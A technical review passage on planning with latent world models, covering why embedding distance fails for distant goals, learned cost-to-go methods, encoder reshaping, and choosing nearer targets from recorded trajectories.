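In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) ran a ranking test on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or placing an object. They trained predictors on top of five fixed, pretrained encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2.

At points along successful expert runs, they compared the expert's next five control steps with 100 random alternatives. The model predicted the five states that each sequence would produce, and the cost was the smallest cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors) from any of those states to a later state in the expert's run. They called the guidance reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences had a lower cost than the expert's.

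With five-step rollouts, guidance was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, while the tasks take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The reliable range did not extend any further on recordings from a real robot. On those recordings, the released V-JEPA 2-AC was close to chance for targets ten steps ahead, though the recordings differed from its training data.

Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its forecasts but did not extend the range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five to ten steps with one of the encoders, V-JEPA 2.1, but training on rollouts of up to twenty steps did not extend it further.

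Forecasting as far ahead as the target helped. For targets twenty steps away, about a third of random sequences beat the expert's when the model forecast five steps, but none did when it forecast twenty. The forecasts were therefore still informative twenty steps ahead.

The most telling experiment replaced both the encoder and the predictor with the simulator, which forecast outcomes exactly, and scored those outcomes by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target state. With a five-step rollout, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty. The learned model succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. Grasping can require a detour, as reaching the door does in TwoRoom. The experiment rules out prediction error as the sole cause, but it tests only distance to the target, and a cost that measured the remaining work might do better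 with the same short rollout.

It also shows a weakness of the pair test. A distance can track progress along a good route and still not distinguish that route from its alternatives. Embedding distance to the target fell almost steadily along the expert's runs, so it looked like a good cost by that measure. But when the target was too far away for the rollout to reach, the candidates all received similar scores.

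Prediction error matters more once the rollout is long enough. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, extending the rollout from five steps to twenty raised success from 16.9% to 36.9% with the learned model and from 3.8% to 55.0% with the exact simulator. Alrasheed and colleagues say that prediction error may explain part of the difference, although the two planners also measured distance differently.

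### Planners that stall

In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied JEPA planners on tasks where an agent pushes a block. The planners used gradient descent, starting from the previous plan. In 12 of 15 test settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block hardly moved while the model kept predicting progress. The agent often moved away and then returned to where it had started, so the planner faced the same situation again and produced almost the same plan.

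To find the cause, they scored 60 plans from each of 101 stalled states twice with the same embedding-distance cost, once on the model's forecasts and once on images of what happened when the simulator executed the plan. The second score contains no rollout error, so comparing the scores separates the two terms of the inequality.

In 98% of the stalls with a T-shaped block, the model's forecasts gave staying in place too low a cost. In some stalls, one of the simple plans tested would have succeeded. The cost computed on simulator images ranked such a plan above staying in place in 58% of those cases, while the cost computed on forecasts never did. The model therefore causes much of the problem, but the cost also contributes, because in 45% of the stalls no simple plan lowered even the simulator-based cost by as much as 5%.

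In PointMaze, the planner stalled for a different reason. The ball had stopped at a local minimum of the planning cost, as the dot does at the TwoRoom wall. The model predicted the cost of staying put to within about 1%. Simple plans could bring the ball closer to the goal, but in at least 93% of these stalls none of them lowered the cost, even when it was computed from simulator images.

The remedies fit this diagnosis. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the planner's own attempts and added a memory that corrects forecasts using errors from earlier in the same episode. The success rate on the T-shaped block rose from 53.3% to 78.7%. In the medium-sized maze, the memory changed the success rate by at most 5.3 percentage points.

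Starting each search from a random plan also stopped the repetition and raised success, but most remaining failures were still stalls. With CEM, the agent also no longer idled, but the block stayed in place in at least 90% of the failures in the three settings examined.

### Where the findings agree and clash

The studies agree that in two navigation tasks, TwoRoom and the medium-sized PointMaze, the forecasts were good enough but embedding distance to the goal was the wrong cost to minimise. Singh fixed this by changing the cost and keeping the 25-step rollout, whereas Alrasheed and colleagues kept their cost and lengthened the rollout. Both fixes address the same problem, which is that the target lies beyond the end of the rollout and the cost can't rank rollouts that stop short of it. Choosing a nearer target also addresses this problem.

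The evidence is less consistent for manipulation. Lee and colleagues traced most of the pushing stalls they examined to bad forecasts, while Alrasheed and colleagues found that an arm failed to reach most of the distant targets even with perfect forecasts. The two experiments probably hit different limits, since the first examined states where the planner was already stuck and the second deliberately placed targets beyond the rollout. On Push-T, Li, Wang and colleagues added a cost trained on the true state of the task to the embedding distance. This ranked candidates much better, but success rose only from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away, and from 16.0% to 22.0% for goals 75 steps away. Pushing seems to need better forecasts as well as a better cost.

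The studies disagree most about learned costs. Singh's learned cost raised success on distant goals to 98%, but Alrasheed and colleagues report that networks trained on demonstrations to score progress did no better than cosine distance. The training data may explain the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues' planner never succeeded when its cost was trained on recordings that rarely included the doorway, but it succeeded every time once they added more doorway examples. Expert demonstrations have a similar gap because they seldom show the poor states that a planner must distinguish from good ones.

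## Learning a cost that estimates the remaining steps

In TwoRoom, embedding distance failed on distant goals because it did not reflect the remaining route, and a learned frame count fixed most of these failures. Other groups have trained similar costs for mazes, robot arms and wheeled robots. Their methods differ in how they estimate the remaining steps from recordings and in which part of the world model they change.

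### Cost-to-go

The cost-to-go of a state is the total cost an agent accumulates in reaching the goal from that state if it acts as well as possible. If every step has a cost of 1, the cost-to-go is the smallest number of steps to the goal.

Suppose a dot moves one unit per step. It stands 5 units to the left of a wall, the goal is 5 units to the right of the wall at the same height, and the only door is about 24.5 units further up. The route through the door is 50 units long, so the cost-to-go is 50. A planner that looks five steps ahead might compare these plans:

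| Five-step plan | Straight-line distance at the end | Cost-to-go at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 50 |
| Move straight at the wall | 5 | 49.5 |
| Move toward the door | 10.2 | 45 |

Straight-line distance favours the plan that runs into the wall, and cost-to-go favours the door. After ten such plans the dot is at the goal, although no plan looked more than five steps ahead. This works because, for any goal at least five steps away,

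V(s, g) = min [5 + V(s₅, g)],

where V is the cost-to-go, s₅ is the state after five actions, and the minimum runs over all five-step action sequences. The 5 is the same for every plan, so the planner can drop it and use C(ẑ_H) = V(ẑ_H, z_g). If V and the forecasts are exact, a five-step search chooses as well as a 50-step search.

A learned V is never exact. In this example, five steps can lower the cost-to-go to 45 or raise it to 55, so the planner must rank states whose values all lie within about 10% of 50. An estimate that is 20 steps too high everywhere leaves the ranking unchanged, but errors of a few steps that vary from state to state can reverse it.

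Reinforcement learning usually uses the negative of this cost, which is called the value function. The trainable critic in LeCun's proposal is a variant of the value function.

### Counting recorded frames

The simplest estimate of cost-to-go is the number of frames between two states in a recording. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, add a cost of this kind to LeWorldModel:

1. Take frames i and j of the same recording, with i before j, and encode both.
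2. Train a network to output j − i from the two embeddings.
3. Pair a frame with one from a different recording, and penalise the network if its output falls below a set margin.

Step 3 matters because the planner will score many states that no recording connects to the goal. A network trained only on connected pairs might rate some of these states as close to the goal. The penalty is sometimes wrong, since two recordings can pass through the same place.

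The number of frames between two states in a recording is never less than the cost-to-go, but it may be more, because the recording may not follow the shortest route. Suppose three recordings lead from the same state to the same goal in 10, 40 and 50 frames. The cost-to-go is at most 10, but a network trained with squared error learns the mean, about 33, and one trained with absolute error learns the median, 40. Frame counting therefore suits recordings that take a fairly direct route to their final state. It also can't produce a label larger than the length of the longest recording.

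### Expectile regression

Expectile regression corrects for wandering by penalising overestimates more than underestimates:

L = |τ − 1[V > y]| · (V − y)².

Here V is the network's estimate, y is the target, and 1[V > y] equals 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the squared error. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) sets τ to 0.03, which gives overestimates a weight of 0.97 and underestimates a weight of 0.03. For the targets 10, 40 and 50, the loss is then lowest at an estimate of about 12, and this estimate approaches 10 as τ approaches zero.

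Their procedure, leaving out the discount discussed below, is:

1. Draw a recorded state, the state n steps after it, and a goal. The goal can be a later frame of the same recording or a frame from another one.
2. If the recording reaches the goal within those n steps, use the exact frame count as y.
3. Otherwise, set y = n + V̄(z_{t+n}, z_g), where V̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network.
4. Adjust the network to lower the expectile loss, with a penalty that grows more slowly than the square for large errors.

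Step 3 lets the network combine recordings. If one recording goes from A to B in 10 steps and another goes from B to C in 15, the network can learn that C is 25 steps from A, even though no recording goes from A to C. With n = 1 and τ near zero, training pushes V(s, g) toward 1 plus the lowest estimate among the states that followed s in the data. This is the shortest-path equation for a graph whose edges are the recorded transitions. The result can still exceed the true cost-to-go if the shortest path uses transitions that were never recorded.

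The preference for low targets causes errors when outcomes are random. If a wheel slips and happens to carry a robot forward, the network treats that outcome as one the robot could have chosen. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, acknowledge this bias in their version of the method.

Both groups also discount later steps. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so d steps cost (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98, moving from 50 steps away to 45 lowers the cost by 1.9, but moving from 200 to 195 lowers it by only 0.09. Destrade and colleagues suspect that this flattening makes their estimates unreliable far from the goal. States and goals that are far apart are also rarely paired in training. Sommer and Schilling use γ = 0.98 for goals 25 steps away and 0.99 for goals 100 steps away.

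### Costs that depend on direction

Some actions are hard to undo. A pusher can shove a block into a corner but can't pull it out again, so the cost-to-go is higher for moving the block out of the corner than for moving it in. Embedding distance is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference.

A quasimetric is a distance without this symmetry. It is never negative, it is zero only from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality: going from A to C never costs more than going from A to B and then from B to C. Cost-to-go has these properties, because the trip through B is one of the available ways to reach C. Sommer and Schilling compute their cost with a formula of this type, and Bai and Xiong use an equivalent one:

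V(z, z_g) = ‖u(z) − u(z_g)‖₂ + maxⱼ max(0, vⱼ(z_g) − vⱼ(z)),

where u and v are learned functions of an embedding. The first term is the same in both directions, and the second can differ. Suppose the first term is 2 for the block in the open and the block in the corner, and v has one component, equal to 3 in the open and 0 in the corner. Shoving the block into the corner then costs 2, and getting it out costs 5.

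The formula can also help where every move is reversible. Take a junction O with three corridors, whose ends A, B and C are each one step from O and two steps from one another. For Euclidean distance to equal the number of steps, O must be the midpoint of both AB and AC. That puts B and C at the same point, although they are two steps apart, however many dimensions the space has. The formula can represent the junction exactly if v has enough components.

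### Training the encoder

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that distances in the latent space are useful. Sommer and Schilling prove this with a change of coordinates. Stretching one direction of a perfect world model's latent space a thousandfold, and adjusting the predictor to match, keeps the forecasts perfect but puts a goal that differs from the current state in that direction far away. Stretching another direction instead can reverse which of two goals is nearer. LeWorldModel's Gaussian term discourages such stretching by controlling how the embeddings spread out, but that spread need not reflect the number of steps left to reach a goal.

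One remedy is to train the encoder so that distance between embeddings approximates cost-to-go. Destrade and colleagues first train the encoder alone with the expectile loss, then train a predictor on its embeddings. They try Euclidean distance and a quasimetric in two environments. The first has a wall and a door in random positions, with either small or large movements in the training trajectories and the test. The second uses mazes with layouts absent from training. Each training set holds 1,000 random trajectories. The table gives success rates over 200 trials for the wall and 80 for the maze.

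| How the encoder learned | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with an anti-collapse loss (the standard model) | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Prediction with a slowly updated target encoder | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Successive states close, random pairs apart | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Successive states at distance 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Value, Euclidean | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
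| Value, quasimetric | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value, Euclidean, with prediction | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Value, quasimetric, with prediction | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Value, Euclidean, with the anti-collapse loss | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Value, Euclidean, with both | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The quasimetric version did best throughout. Its lead in the maze is nine percentage points over 80 trials, which could be chance, but its lead with small movements at the wall is too large to be chance. Destrade and colleagues attribute the quasimetric's advantage over Euclidean distance to its greater flexibility, which fits the junction example. The advantage does not come from directed dynamics, since the dot can move both ways through the door.

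Euclidean value training did slightly worse than the standard model in the maze. Training the encoder on prediction and value together lowered success in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The two losses may conflict because the prediction loss encourages the embedding to contain whatever is predictable, while the value loss constrains every distance between embeddings.

Hu and colleagues also reshape the encoder, but they use state labels instead of step counts. They found that LeWorldModel's embedding distances barely track differences in task state. The rank correlation was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on the cube task, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. Their explanation is that the embedding contains the task state, but in directions that contribute little to the distance. This matches what Li, Wang and colleagues found in TwoRoom.

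SCALE (state-calibrated latent embeddings) adds the term 1 − r to LeWorldModel's training loss. Here r is the correlation, over sampled pairs of frames, between squared embedding distance and squared distance between the task states recorded by the simulator, such as a block's position and angle. Half the pairs take both frames from the same clip, and the rest take them from different episodes. Planning requires no state labels or extra computation.

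The control uses the same labels to train the encoder through a readout network that predicts the state. This makes the state easy to recover without requiring it to affect distance. The table shows average success over five search budgets and two training runs, with a variant of CEM as the planner.

| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE | Readout control | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
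| Reacher | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| TwoRoom | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

TwoRoom gives the clearest evidence that distance matters separately from recoverable information, since SCALE gained ten points there and the control gained less than one. On Push-T the control did as well as SCALE, perhaps because its forecasts were slightly more accurate. Gains elsewhere were modest, and with ordinary CEM the gain on Reacher was only 0.3 points. SCALE measures difference in state, which ignores walls, so it should help least when the route to the goal is much longer than the straight line.

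### Adding a cost to a frozen model

Engineers can add a separate cost network to a trained model without changing its encoder or predictor. Sommer and Schilling did this with LeWorldModel and PLDM, using the expectile procedure and the quasimetric formula. They also replaced the search with RP1, a network that takes a plan, its estimated cost-to-go and the gradient of that estimate, and outputs a better plan. RP1 repeats this eight times and uses 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM.

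The table compares CEM using embedding distance, CEM using the learned cost, and RP1 using the same learned cost. Reacher has a loose and a tight tolerance for the arm's final pose.

| Task | LeWorldModel: distance / learned / RP1 | PLDM: distance / learned / RP1 |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0 / 100.0 / 100.0% | 93.3 / 100.0 / 98.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3 / 73.0 / 99.3% | 52.0 / 49.3 / 94.0% |
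| Reacher, loose | 98.7 / 88.0 / 100.0% | 96.7 / 75.3 / 99.3% |
| Reacher, tight | 80.3 / 63.3 / 95.3% | 80.0 / 56.3 / 87.3% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0 / 80.0 / 92.7% | 62.7 / 75.3 / 85.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0 / 77.7 / 85.3% | 58.7 / 69.3 / 83.7% |

The raw success rates understate the gains on the cube task, because an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56.0% of the 25-step trials and 45.3% of the 100-step trials. On the more distant goals, CEM with LeWorldModel rose from 23% to 59% of the possible improvement over doing nothing.

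In TwoRoom with PLDM, the learned cost didn't help CEM reach distant goals, but it did contain useful guidance, because RP1 reached 94.0% of those goals with the same cost. The comparison favours RP1, however, because Sommer and Schilling chose each cost network from several training checkpoints by how well RP1 performed with it. This selection took 43,200 simulator episodes for each combination of task, goal distance and world model, which would be impractical on a real robot.

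A network can also learn the order of states without learning how many steps separate them. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, take three frames from a recording, at times t, t + k and t + k + Δ. They train a distance d on LeWorldModel's frozen embeddings with the loss

max(0, m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) − d(z_t, z_{t+k+Δ})).

The loss is zero when the later frame's distance from the first frame exceeds the middle frame's by at least the margin m. During planning, the fixed state is the goal instead of the first frame, and the planner compares earlier states with it. Yu and Ye use a symmetric distance, so the learned order is most reliable for planning when actions are reversible.

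The network has 182,000 weights, 1.6% of the size of the world model. The planner uses gradient descent. The table shows averages over three random seeds, with 50 tasks in each environment. FourRoom is similar to TwoRoom but larger, and it contains distracting objects.

| Task | Embedding distance | Time-to-Goal, end of rollout | Time-to-Goal, whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 48.3% |
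| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 42.0% |

Average success rose from 32.7% to 63.0% with the end-of-rollout cost. The best of the hierarchical planners that Yu and Ye compared still did better in the two navigation tasks, with 73.3% in AntMaze and 96.0% in FourRoom. On the cube task, they also shortened the initial planning horizon from four steps to two, which may explain part of the gain there.

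Averaging the cost over the whole rollout ruined planning on the cube task, probably because it penalises the steps where the arm approaches the cube and prepares to grip it.

Yu and Ye also checked how often each cost correctly ranked two states five control steps apart when both were far from the goal. With the Time-to-Goal cost, accuracy rose from 50.3% (about chance) to 61.5% in FourRoom and from 53.4% to 67.7% in AntMaze. Even modest accuracy can evidently help, since a planner compares the end states of many candidate plans and replans. But the test may favour the Time-to-Goal cost, because the recordings came from runs that used it, and a planner that minimises a cost tends to produce trajectories along which that cost falls.

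### Widening the training region

All these methods learn from existing recordings. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, collect new ones with the planner itself. They rely on the fact that embedding distance often works near the goal, and extend the useful region outward:

1. Place a ball at starting positions close to a goal and plan with the current cost, which at first is plain embedding distance.
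2. Record each attempt and whether it succeeded. From successful attempts, cut out any loops and keep pairs of states, with the later state counting as better. From failed attempts, rank states by their similarity to successful routes.
3. Train a small adapter, a network that changes the embeddings only for the cost calculation, so that better states lie closer to the goal.
4. Repeat with the new cost, then add starting positions farther away.

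Their encoder is I-JEPA, a pretrained image network, and both the encoder and the predictor stay frozen. In DotWall, a task like TwoRoom, they used 12 training goals, eight nested regions and 6,121 attempts. On 50 trials with new goals, the number of successes rose from 27 to 49. Most of the gain came from goals in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a U-shaped PointMaze, successes rose from 41 to 48 out of 50.

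They then moved the wall and the door without retraining the adapter. The adapter's cost ranked 85.8% of position pairs in the same order as the true route length, compared with 71.9% for plain distance. For positions across the wall from the goal, it ranked 77.1% correctly, compared with 48.5%. The adapter had therefore learned something that applies beyond one map, although they did not test whether planning also improved in the new layouts. They also compared the adapter only with plain distance, so the results don't show how much widening the region gradually helped. A scene with several movable objects would need far more starting positions than a ball with two coordinates.

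### Training the predictor to rank plans

Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, keep both the encoder and the distance fixed and train the predictor instead. They take a recorded drive toward a goal, add small, medium and large random changes to its actions, and forecast where each altered sequence would end. If sequence i strays farther from the recorded path than sequence j, the loss is

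max(0, m + cⱼ − cᵢ),

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the planning costs of the two sequences. The loss is zero only when the sequence that strays farther costs more by at least the margin m, and m grows with the difference between the two deviations. The cost is the cosine distance between the forecast and the goal image's embedding. A second loss keeps the forecast for the recorded actions accurate.

They trained and tested on recordings from six kinds of robot. With DINOv2 as the encoder, 1,000 steps of this training cut the average heading error of the plans from 9.12° to 7.63° and the average position error from 1.12 m to 0.99 m. A contrastive loss raised the heading error to 13.80°. It pushes the forecasts for reordered actions away from the true outcome regardless of how far the path deviates, so it doesn't provide the graded order that CEM needs among its candidates.

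The evaluation measures error as deviation from the recorded path, and the ranking loss penalises the same deviation, so both count a different but equally good route as an error. Because the encoder and distance are fixed, training can raise a poor plan's cost only by changing its forecast, which may not make the forecast more accurate. On a real wheeled robot, the planner reached its target in all five trials, but that is too few to be conclusive.

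### Where plain distance does better

In the Reacher results above, the learned cost lowered CEM's success with both world models. With LeWorldModel, success fell by 10.7 percentage points at the loose tolerance and 17.0 at the tight one. The learned cost is likely too imprecise near the goal, where only a step or two remain and a small error in the estimate can hide the difference between a correct pose and a near miss. Embedding distance, by contrast, keeps falling as the current and goal images become more alike.

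Bai and Xiong found the same problem on Push-T. Their method trains the encoder, predictor and step-count network together, and lets the planner use either the learned cost or plain distance. With everything else fixed, the planner succeeded in 69.0% of Push-T trials with the learned cost and 86.0% with plain distance. Yet the learned cost had a higher rank correlation with the number of steps between recorded states, 0.91 against 0.79. A higher correlation on recorded states therefore doesn't guarantee better planning.

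Nearly all the failures with the learned cost came after the pusher touched the block, when the task requires fine control of position and angle. Of 50 trials, about 14 failed at that stage with the learned cost and 6 with plain distance. Switching from the learned cost to plain distance near contact raised success only to 77.6%, so the learned cost also seems to have guided the pusher to the block less well than plain distance did. These goals were close enough for plain distance to work from the start.

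Bai and Xiong therefore use the learned cost for TwoRoom and Reacher, and return to plain distance for Push-T and the cube:

| Task | LeWorldModel | Temporal-Distance-JEPA | Cost used by Temporal-Distance-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 97.4% | 100.0% | Learned |
| Reacher | 96.0% | 97.0% | Learned |
| Push-T | 83.6% | 86.0% | Plain distance |
| Cube | 68.0% | 82.2% | Plain distance |

The cube result shows that step counts can improve an encoder even when the planner doesn't use the learned cost, though some of the gain may come from the method's training on five-step rollouts. On Push-T, removing that rollout training lowered success with plain distance from 85.3% to 60.0%, and replacing the directed formula with a symmetric one lowered it to 57.3%. The advantage on Reacher depends on a cost that mixes the end of the rollout with its average. When the planner scored only the end, Temporal-Distance-JEPA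 fell to 74% and LeWorldModel to 86%. Each result comes from a single trained model, and only the planner's random seed varied.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the recordings. If they go fairly directly from place to place, training on frame counts or rankings is simple and needs no rewards. If they wander, expectile regression is the better choice, because it can find short routes and combine pieces of different recordings. It still needs recordings of every piece of the route. If no recording passes through a door, the model cannot learn that the door leads to the goal, whichever loss is used. A team that can run the robot safely, recognise success and choose where each attempt starts can fill such gaps with the expanding curriculum.

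A cost network trained only on real embeddings can misjudge predicted ones, as Singh found in TwoRoom, so its training should also include predicted embeddings. If the predictions are poor, improving the predictor comes first, since even an exact cost-to-go can't correct a prediction that puts the block in the wrong place.

SCALE is attractive when state labels are available, especially for simulated manipulation, where an object's position and angle describe most of the task. Real robots measure their own joints but usually not the objects around them, so getting labels may require extra sensors or manual work. When a wall or detour separates two similar states, the number of steps between them provides information that the labels lack.

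The learned cost should be a quasimetric when the dynamics are directed. A symmetric distance can be enough when they are reversible, but a quasimetric is still a reasonable default because it adds little computation and also did better in the reversible wall task. For goals within the planner's reach, particularly those that require precise contact, plain embedding distance should still be tested alongside the learned cost, because it did better on Reacher and Push-T with the same search.

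## Choosing nearer targets from recorded data

Embedding distance guides a planner well when the goal is only a few steps away. For a more distant goal, the planner can keep the same model and cost function but target a nearer recorded state on a route to the goal. Each time it replans, it picks a state further along. The world model's training data already contains such states, so the method needs no further training.

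### A stall with perfect forecasts

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that the choice of target can stop a planner even when nothing else is wrong. In their example, a point moves along the U-shaped curve (s, s²). It can only move to the right, and one plan can raise s by at most 0.625. The goal is at s = 2, so the squared distance to it is

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)².

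This is 15.3 at s = −1.5 and 18.7 at s = −0.875, the farthest point a single plan can reach. Every shorter move also ends farther from the goal than the start is, because the point has to go down one side of the U before it can climb the other. Staying put therefore has the lowest cost, and even a planner with exact forecasts and a perfect search never moves. The same planner reaches the goal in six plans if it aims in turn at s = −0.875, −0.25, 0.375, 1, 1.625 and 2.

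### Building and following the graph

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, find such targets automatically:

1. Encode every fifth frame of the training recordings. Each embedding becomes a node.
2. Draw a one-way link from each node to the next node of the same recording.
3. Join each node, in both directions, to the ten nodes with the most similar embeddings. Leave out any pair that is farther apart than two successive nodes of a recording typically are.
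4. Find the nodes nearest to the current image and the goal image, and compute the shortest path between them.
5. Aim at the node K moves along this path (K = 6 in mazes). If the goal is no more than K moves away, or no path exists, aim at the goal itself.
6. Plan with CEM, execute the beginning of the plan, take a new image and return to step 4.

Step 3 relies on embedding distance only between very similar frames, where it is most trustworthy.

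For example, in a small version of TwoRoom, recording 1 contains nodes A and B, and recording 2 contains C, D and E. The dot is at A and the goal is E, on the other side of the wall.

| Node | Position relative to the doorway | Straight-line distance to E | Moves to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 left, 12 below | 19.2 | 4 |
| B | in the doorway | 26.0 | 3 |
| C | in the doorway | 26.0 | 2 |
| D | 5 right, 12 below | 13.0 | 1 |
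| E | 10 right, 24 below | 0 | 0 |

The recordings supply the links A→B, C→D and D→E. B and C look alike, so step 3 joins them, and the shortest path is A, B, C, D, E. Neither recording goes from A to E, so there would be no route without this join. A planner that aims straight at E would move the dot to the wall and then down along it, away from the doorway. With K = 2, the planner aims first at C, which is 13 units away with nothing in the way. If the dot reaches the doorway and the planner matches the new image to C, the next target is E, which is then two moves away.

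Progress toward the target is also progress toward the goal. Let d(x, g) be the length of the shortest path from the current node x to the goal g. The target a lies on that path, so d(x, g) = d(x, a) + d(a, g). If the plan ends at a node y that is closer to a than x was, then

d(y, g) ≤ d(y, a) + d(a, g) < d(x, g).

This holds even if the dot doesn't reach the target. But the guarantee applies to distance in the graph, which matches real distance only if the joins are sound.

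### Separating the target from the search

Sakib and colleagues also changed how the planner scores a rollout. They use the smallest distance to the target at any step, so a plan can pass through the target without stopping there. They tested each of the two changes alone with the same frozen LeWorldModel, on 150 start-goal pairs per task.

| Target | Scoring | PointMaze-Medium, 200 steps away | TwoRoom, 75 steps away |
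|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | End of a 25-step rollout | 12% | 32% |
| Final goal | Closest point of a 50-step rollout | 9% | 61% |
| Graph node | End of a 25-step rollout | 85% | 66% |
| Graph node | Closest point of a 50-step rollout | 87% | 94% |

In PointMaze-Medium, the new target accounts for almost the whole gain. However, more search can improve on the 9%. With a 100-step rollout and 1,000 sequences per round instead of 300, the planner reached 28% of the distant goals. In the same runs, it reached 89% with graph targets.

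In a larger maze, with goals 400 steps away, the full method raised success from 8% to 87%. When Sakib and colleagues retrained the world model with identical settings, the method reached 76%, so the exact figure depends on the training run.

### Targets for pushing and grasping

On Push-T, with goals 150 steps away, the maze settings raised success only from 5% to 30%. More than half of the moves on the planned routes were joins between recordings, and about a fifth of those joins shifted the block by more than 15 pixels. No recorded push connects the block's positions before and after such a join, so the pusher may be unable to follow the route.

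Sakib and colleagues therefore give each join a length of 3 and each recorded transition a length of 1, so a route switches recordings only if this saves more than two moves. With targets three moves ahead, the longer joins raised success from 30% to 72%. Moving the target closer without lengthening the joins left success at 30%.

Their most striking manipulation result came from Meta-World, with a different released JEPA planner. Given the final goal image, the planner failed in all 72 episodes of six object tasks. With the same cost function, it succeeded in 65 when it aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration. The arm affects the image distance far more than the object does, so a planner with only the final image tends to match the arm's pose and neglect the object. A nearby demonstration frame avoids much of this problem, because an arm that follows the recorded poses closely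 also moves the object as recorded.

The 65 successes are an upper bound. Each demonstration came from the same episode being tested, and the simulator replaced the learned predictor, so every forecast was exact.

*GEMS* (Zhao, Payani and Ding, 2026) shows how much harder Meta-World is without these advantages. Its experiments used a learned world model and drew targets only from training episodes. Metro-WM, another planner that picks targets from a graph of frames, succeeded in 2.8% of trials on Meta-World and 37.8% on Push-T. The planner introduced in *GEMS* succeeded in 54.1% and 68.4%, respectively. It trains a network to propose each target, as *SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) does, and can replace the proposal with the nearest recorded frame. *GEMS* did not test the method of Sakib and colleagues, but its results suggest that choosing targets from recorded frames alone works poorly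 on these tasks.

### Retrieving a matching segment

Liu and colleagues choose targets without a graph. They search the recordings for a segment whose first frame resembles the current image and whose last frame resembles the goal image. If the goal is H steps from the start and the planner has executed t steps, the segment is H − t steps long, with a minimum of five. The target is the frame five steps into the best match, and CEM searches for five actions that lead there.

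They tested this on 128 start-goal pairs per task, with goals 100 to 150 steps away. The table compares it with LeWorldModel's usual planner and two versions of the same five-step search. One aims at the final goal, and the other at the output of a network trained to predict the state five steps ahead on a recorded route.

| Task | Usual planner | Five-step search, final goal | Five-step search, learned target | Five-step search, recorded target |
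|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 15.6% | 7.0% | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Push-T | 7.0% | 2.3% | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| Reacher | 66.4% | 25.8% | 54.7% | 75.8% |
| TwoRoom | 17.2% | 1.6% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean | 26.6% | 9.2% | 55.7% | 59.8% |

The rise from 9.2% to 59.8% is due to the target alone, since nothing else differs. It is fairer to measure the practical benefit from 26.6%, because the usual planner looks 25 steps ahead. The learned target was closer to the true next state on all four tasks but led to lower success on two.

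Further controls support the main result. On every task, two rounds of CEM with a recorded target beat 30 rounds with the final goal. When Liu and colleagues displaced the start with five unrelated actions before planning, recorded targets still raised mean success from 7.4% to 55.1%. A separate set of 512 pairs gave almost the same gain as the main test.

Another control replayed the actions of the best-matching segment, with a new match every five steps and no world model, and succeeded in 83.0% of trials. Using the model to choose among the actions of the eight best segments gave 83.8%. After the displacement, the success rates were 65.6% without the model and 72.3% with it. Most of this gain came from Push-T, where the model raised success from 18.0% to 47.7%. Finding a good segment therefore accounts for much of the success when the recordings include actions and the robot starts near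 a recorded state. The world model helps more when the robot has drifted from the recording and contact has to be precise.

The method also requires H, which is easy to supply in a test that takes both images from one recording. A person who photographs a finished task usually doesn't know how many steps it will take. When Sakib and colleagues set H three times too large in their own version of the method, success fell from 80% to 11% in PointMaze-Medium and from 65% to 0% on Push-T. The method was a rival to their own planner, but their version had come close to the published Push-T results when H was correct.

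### What the recordings must provide

The recordings have to connect the start to the goal. A graph can do this by joining several recordings. In PointMaze-Medium, removing the joins cut success from 86% to 6%. With them, the planner still reached 63% of the goals when the graph contained only 1% of the training episodes, and 90% when the graph was built entirely from random movement. Retrieving a single segment is more restrictive. When the start and goal came from different recordings in the larger maze, it succeeded in 9% of trials, compared with 45% for the graph.

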